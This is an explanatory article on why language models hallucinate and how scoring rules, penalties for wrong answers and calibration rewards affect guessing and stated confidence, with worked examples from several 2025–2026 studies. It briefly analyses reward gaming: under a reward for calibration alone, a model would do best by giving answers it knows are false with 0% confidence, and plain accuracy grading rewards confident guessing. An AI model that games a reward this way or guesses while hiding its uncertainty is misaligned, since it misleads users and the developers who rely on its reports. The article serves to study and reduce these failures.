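When a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the relevant fact, sharpening can make it nearly certain of a wrong guess. Suppose a model recognizes a researcher but knows none of their papers. It gives a famous paper in the same field a probability of 0.4 and thirty others 0.02 each. Repeated sampling would reveal this uncertainty, but sharpening with a = 2 raises the famous paper's probability to 0.93, whether or not the researcher wrote it. In the earlier example of an underconfident model, the same probabilities belonged to an answer that was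 right 95% of the time, and sharpening greatly improved accuracy. A developer can't tell from the probabilities alone which of the two cases applies.

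## Scoring and training that separate the answer from the stated confidence

Choosing the most likely answer and reporting how likely it is to be correct are separate tasks, so a model can in principle do both. Ordinary tests score only the answer, which encourages guessing. Test designers can counter this by penalizing wrong answers, and developers can reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. Both methods discourage low-confidence guesses, but neither reliably catches a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

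### Why ordinary grading favours guessing

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. Its lead of 4.6 points comes with 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

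The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions per 100 than before and got about six more right, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, and ordinary grading had counted those refusals against it.

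### The penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
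|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 |

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer under the lowest penalty and decline under the other two. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) An overconfident model that assigns the same answer an 80% chance of being right will answer at the 0.75 threshold and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

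An equivalent rule gives one point for a correct answer, t points for declining, and none for a wrong answer. At a threshold of t = 0.75, declining earns 0.75 points and the 60% answer earns 0.6 on average, so declining is again better.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer would be harmless and decline otherwise.

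### The experiment in *Nature*

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple consistency check on four models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, to see which kind of test would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and "I don't know" if they didn't.

Each cell below gives the result without the check, then with it. The wrong-answer column is the accuracy minus the reported score at a penalty of 1.

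| Model | Right, rule not stated | Wrong, rule not stated | Score, no penalty stated in prompt | Score, penalty of 1 stated in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

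The check removed many errors on ordinary questions but lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score, including when wrong answers carried no penalty.

The result without a penalty is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the method there. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The comparison at a penalty of 1 is fairer because the check is the same.

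Most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it in the prompt, the check improved all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule in the prompt also helped, by letting the models adjust how often they answered. Without the check, stating the rule raised Grok's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

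The models still didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. This is direct evidence of overconfidence that doesn't depend on stated probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to decline when a test question includes the penalty for a wrong answer, but still guess in ordinary conversations. Tests that leave the penalty unstated are closer to normal use, but their designers have to decide how bad each error is.

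### How accuracy and hallucination come apart

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that penalizes wrong answers. Its publisher, the testing company Artificial Analysis, updated the questions in October 2026. The company's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right:

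$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 69% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

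| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score (penalty 1) | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer, whereas Gemini usually declines to answer. If neither model changed how it answered, Claude would score higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%, and Gemini would score higher when the penalty is larger.

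Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

The rate also differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Of the questions Claude answers either correctly or incorrectly, it gets about 24% wrong (22 out of 90), far below 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure is about 7%.

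When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The top net score has since risen to 54, even though an update removed easy questions and lowered most models' scores. Claude now has the highest accuracy, and Gemini has the lowest hallucination rate.

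Rankings that include these measures may shift developers' incentives, depending on the formula. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark 10% of the weight in its Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination 5%. If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that knows more can score lower. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 5. Turning one refusal into a right answer adds 0.10 points to the index for accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate from 25/30 to 25/29, which subtracts 0.14 points. By contrast, a new right answer always raises the net score.

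### Why a calibration score isn't enough

On some tests, the model must give a probability with each answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always gave a false answer with 0% confidence would have perfect calibration, and one that always gave a true answer with 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration.

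The same problem arises in training. Suppose a developer rewards only the accuracy of the stated confidence, using minus the squared error from the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states that probability, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). That is −0.24 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, so the model would do best by giving answers it knows to be false.

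### A reward for both the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding the two rewards together. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

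$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model reports q = p and negative otherwise, so reporting q = p maximizes the expected reward for any answer. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. When q = p, the expected reward is 0.36 for the more likely answer and 0.09 for the other. Claiming 90% confidence in the more likely answer lowers its expected reward to 0.27.

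Training with this reward can still lead the model to give the same answer to a question every time. Its answer probabilities no longer need to reflect its uncertainty, because it states its confidence as a separate number.

This reward is closely related to the confidence thresholds. Imagine grading one answer at every threshold t from 0 to 1, with t points for declining, where the model answers whenever q is above t. Its average score is

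$$\int_0^q z\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt=qz+\frac{1-q^2}{2}=\frac{1+R}{2}$$

Maximizing the calibration reward is therefore the same as doing well on average across all thresholds. A test with a single threshold only checks whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of that threshold.

Log loss is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work here as a replacement for the squared error. An honest model's expected reward would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is about −0.07 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would again earn more, because its reward is 0. Giving correctness more weight only partly solves the problem, because the penalty still outweighs it for answers whose chance of being right is low enough. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scoring rules if the penalty is bounded and correctness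 has enough weight.

### Results on questions and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, mathematics and a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each HotpotQA prompt had eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones from two thirds of the prompts. They tested each model on similar questions and on several other question sets.

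| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

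The untrained model appears twice because the test questions differ. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness had the same expected calibration error (ECE) as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. The combined reward nearly eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The combined reward also improved discrimination, which rescaling an existing model's confidence can't do. AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69 with the combined reward and 0.50, which is chance level, with the correctness reward. On mathematics, the figures were 0.67 and 0.47.

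A separate classifier, trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers, was competitive. It had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, and its AUROC on mathematics was higher, at 0.78. But it requires running a second large model, and it did worse on unfamiliar question sets. It could be the better choice for a system with one narrow task because it doesn't change the answers.

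Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty is not enough by itself to calibrate it. The model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when the prompt asked for an analysis. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing one, and used about half as many tokens.

### The cost in accuracy and later methods

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy. They trained three models on mathematics and averaged the results over six tests, including difficult competition problems. In their own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls if this confidence differs from the model's confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

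| Model | Correctness reward | Damani and colleagues' reward | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

The original calibration reward lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points. RL-ARC recovered some of the lost accuracy for every model and reduced ECE further. On question sets unlike the training problems, the calibration reward raised accuracy for two of the three models.

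The formula for the expected reward suggests one possible cause. Under the correctness reward, making an answer 10 percentage points more likely to be right always adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under the combined reward, going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Training may therefore do less to improve answers to hard problems. Neither paper tests this explanation.

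RL-ARC's extra terms also make honest reporting slightly unprofitable. If both terms have strength λ, the best stated confidence for an answer that is right with probability p is

$$q=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

With λ = 0.5, a model's stated confidence should be 54% when the true figure is 60%. This bias toward caution may help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but the reward no longer guarantees calibration even in theory.

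Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, avoided the loss of accuracy by keeping the answers fixed and training only the stated confidence. For each question, they sampled several answers from the original model and measured how much their meanings varied. They then used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts this variation into a probability of error. Finally, they trained the model to state that probability without sampling again.

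On new questions from the two trivia sets used for training, the method had an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a reward based on the squared error. On grade-school mathematics, which neither method used for training, the figures were 3.15% and 33.28%. The two methods separated right from wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 on trivia and 0.67 for both on mathematics. The method therefore improved the level of the confidence but not its ability to detect errors. The experiment covered only one model.

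Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities are consistent. A model might give 70% to a statement and 50% to its opposite. Damani and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar questions, their model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers still often added up to more than 100%. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that common ways of reducing calibration error don't remove these contradictions. It proposes penalizing a model when someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting at its stated probabilities. This improved consistency more than fine-tuning on the Brier score did.

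### What trained confidence tracks

A calibration reward compares a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its answer, but the model has to predict whether it is correct from information it already has. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what information models use by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering and without step-by-step reasoning.

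The researchers compared these predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whether or not the favoured option was right:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of one of them. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and Canberra 0.03 in a four-option question about Australia's capital, its accuracy is 0.03 and its consistency is 0.90.

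After training, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on test questions averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. But the trained confidence tracked different quantities depending on how much the test topics differed from the training topics.

| Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
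|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test closely resembled the training problems, whereas the medical test covered different specialities from those in training. On medical questions that the model reliably got wrong, its confidence after training was far too high. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's actual accuracy was often close to zero.

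The pattern held across most of the models. After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the more a question differed from the training questions. The ability to track consistency also appeared earlier in training.

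Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn two things. The first is to gauge how concentrated their own beliefs are, which they can do on any question, so this skill transfers widely. The second is how often they are right on particular topics, which an outside observer could also learn and which helps only with similar questions.

Other evidence partly supports this account. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) bases the claim in its title on tests in which models could abstain. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Confidence training improved both calibration and discrimination in unfamiliar fields, including medicine and law. However, training a model to rate its confidence in single answers didn't help it compare its confidence in two answers, or vice versa,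 so it had to train on both tasks to improve at both.

These findings are compatible. Consistent answers are usually right more often than inconsistent ones. So a model that learns to report consistency will have better calibration and discrimination in many fields, but it will still be too confident where it is consistently wrong.

### What this means for high-certainty errors

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model gives 700 right answers and 50 wrong ones with probability 0.97 each, and 250 wrong guesses with probability 0.1 each. Training that uses only consistency as its signal can at best teach the model to state 93.3% confidence for the 750 consistent answers, since 700 of them are right, and 0% for the guesses.

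This confidence has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold of 0.9, the model declines all 250 guesses and answers the rest, so it scores 700 − 9 × 50 = 250 points. All 50 high-certainty errors remain, each with a stated confidence of 93.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes them, but the model then declines the 700 right answers too.

The methods of Kalai et al. and Jenane et al. both depend on variation between samples, so they share this weakness. In the *Nature* experiment, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed the consistency check, and about two thirds of Claude's did. Not all of these were high-certainty errors, since two uncertain guesses can agree by chance.

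In Jenane and colleagues' method, wrong answers get the same target confidence as right answers with similar variation. If 93.3% of the answers with little variation are right, the fitted curve assigns all of them a confidence of about 93.3%. A reward based on correctness could do better because it gives high-certainty errors a lower reward than right answers, but the model can use that difference only if it has some internal sign that distinguishes the two.

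Yax and colleagues' results suggest that training often fails to find such a sign on unfamiliar topics, but they don't prove that none exists. Their models answered without reasoning, and the researchers read confidence from the network's internal activity instead of using reinforcement learning to train the models to state it. Damani and colleagues' models could reason about an answer before rating it, which might bring up a fact that contradicts the answer. This could help with errors on questions a model can otherwise answer, but it is less likely to help when the model has learned a falsehood and everything it recalls supports that falsehood.

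Training on more topics would make the model's confidence track its accuracy more widely, but it requires correct answers for those topics, which developers could also use to correct the model's mistakes directly. Confidence training would help mainly on new questions of a similar kind. For example, the model could learn that it is often wrong about drug doses, even if it can't identify which of its answers are false. For a consistent error on an unfamiliar topic, checking an outside source is more promising than asking the model for its confidence again.
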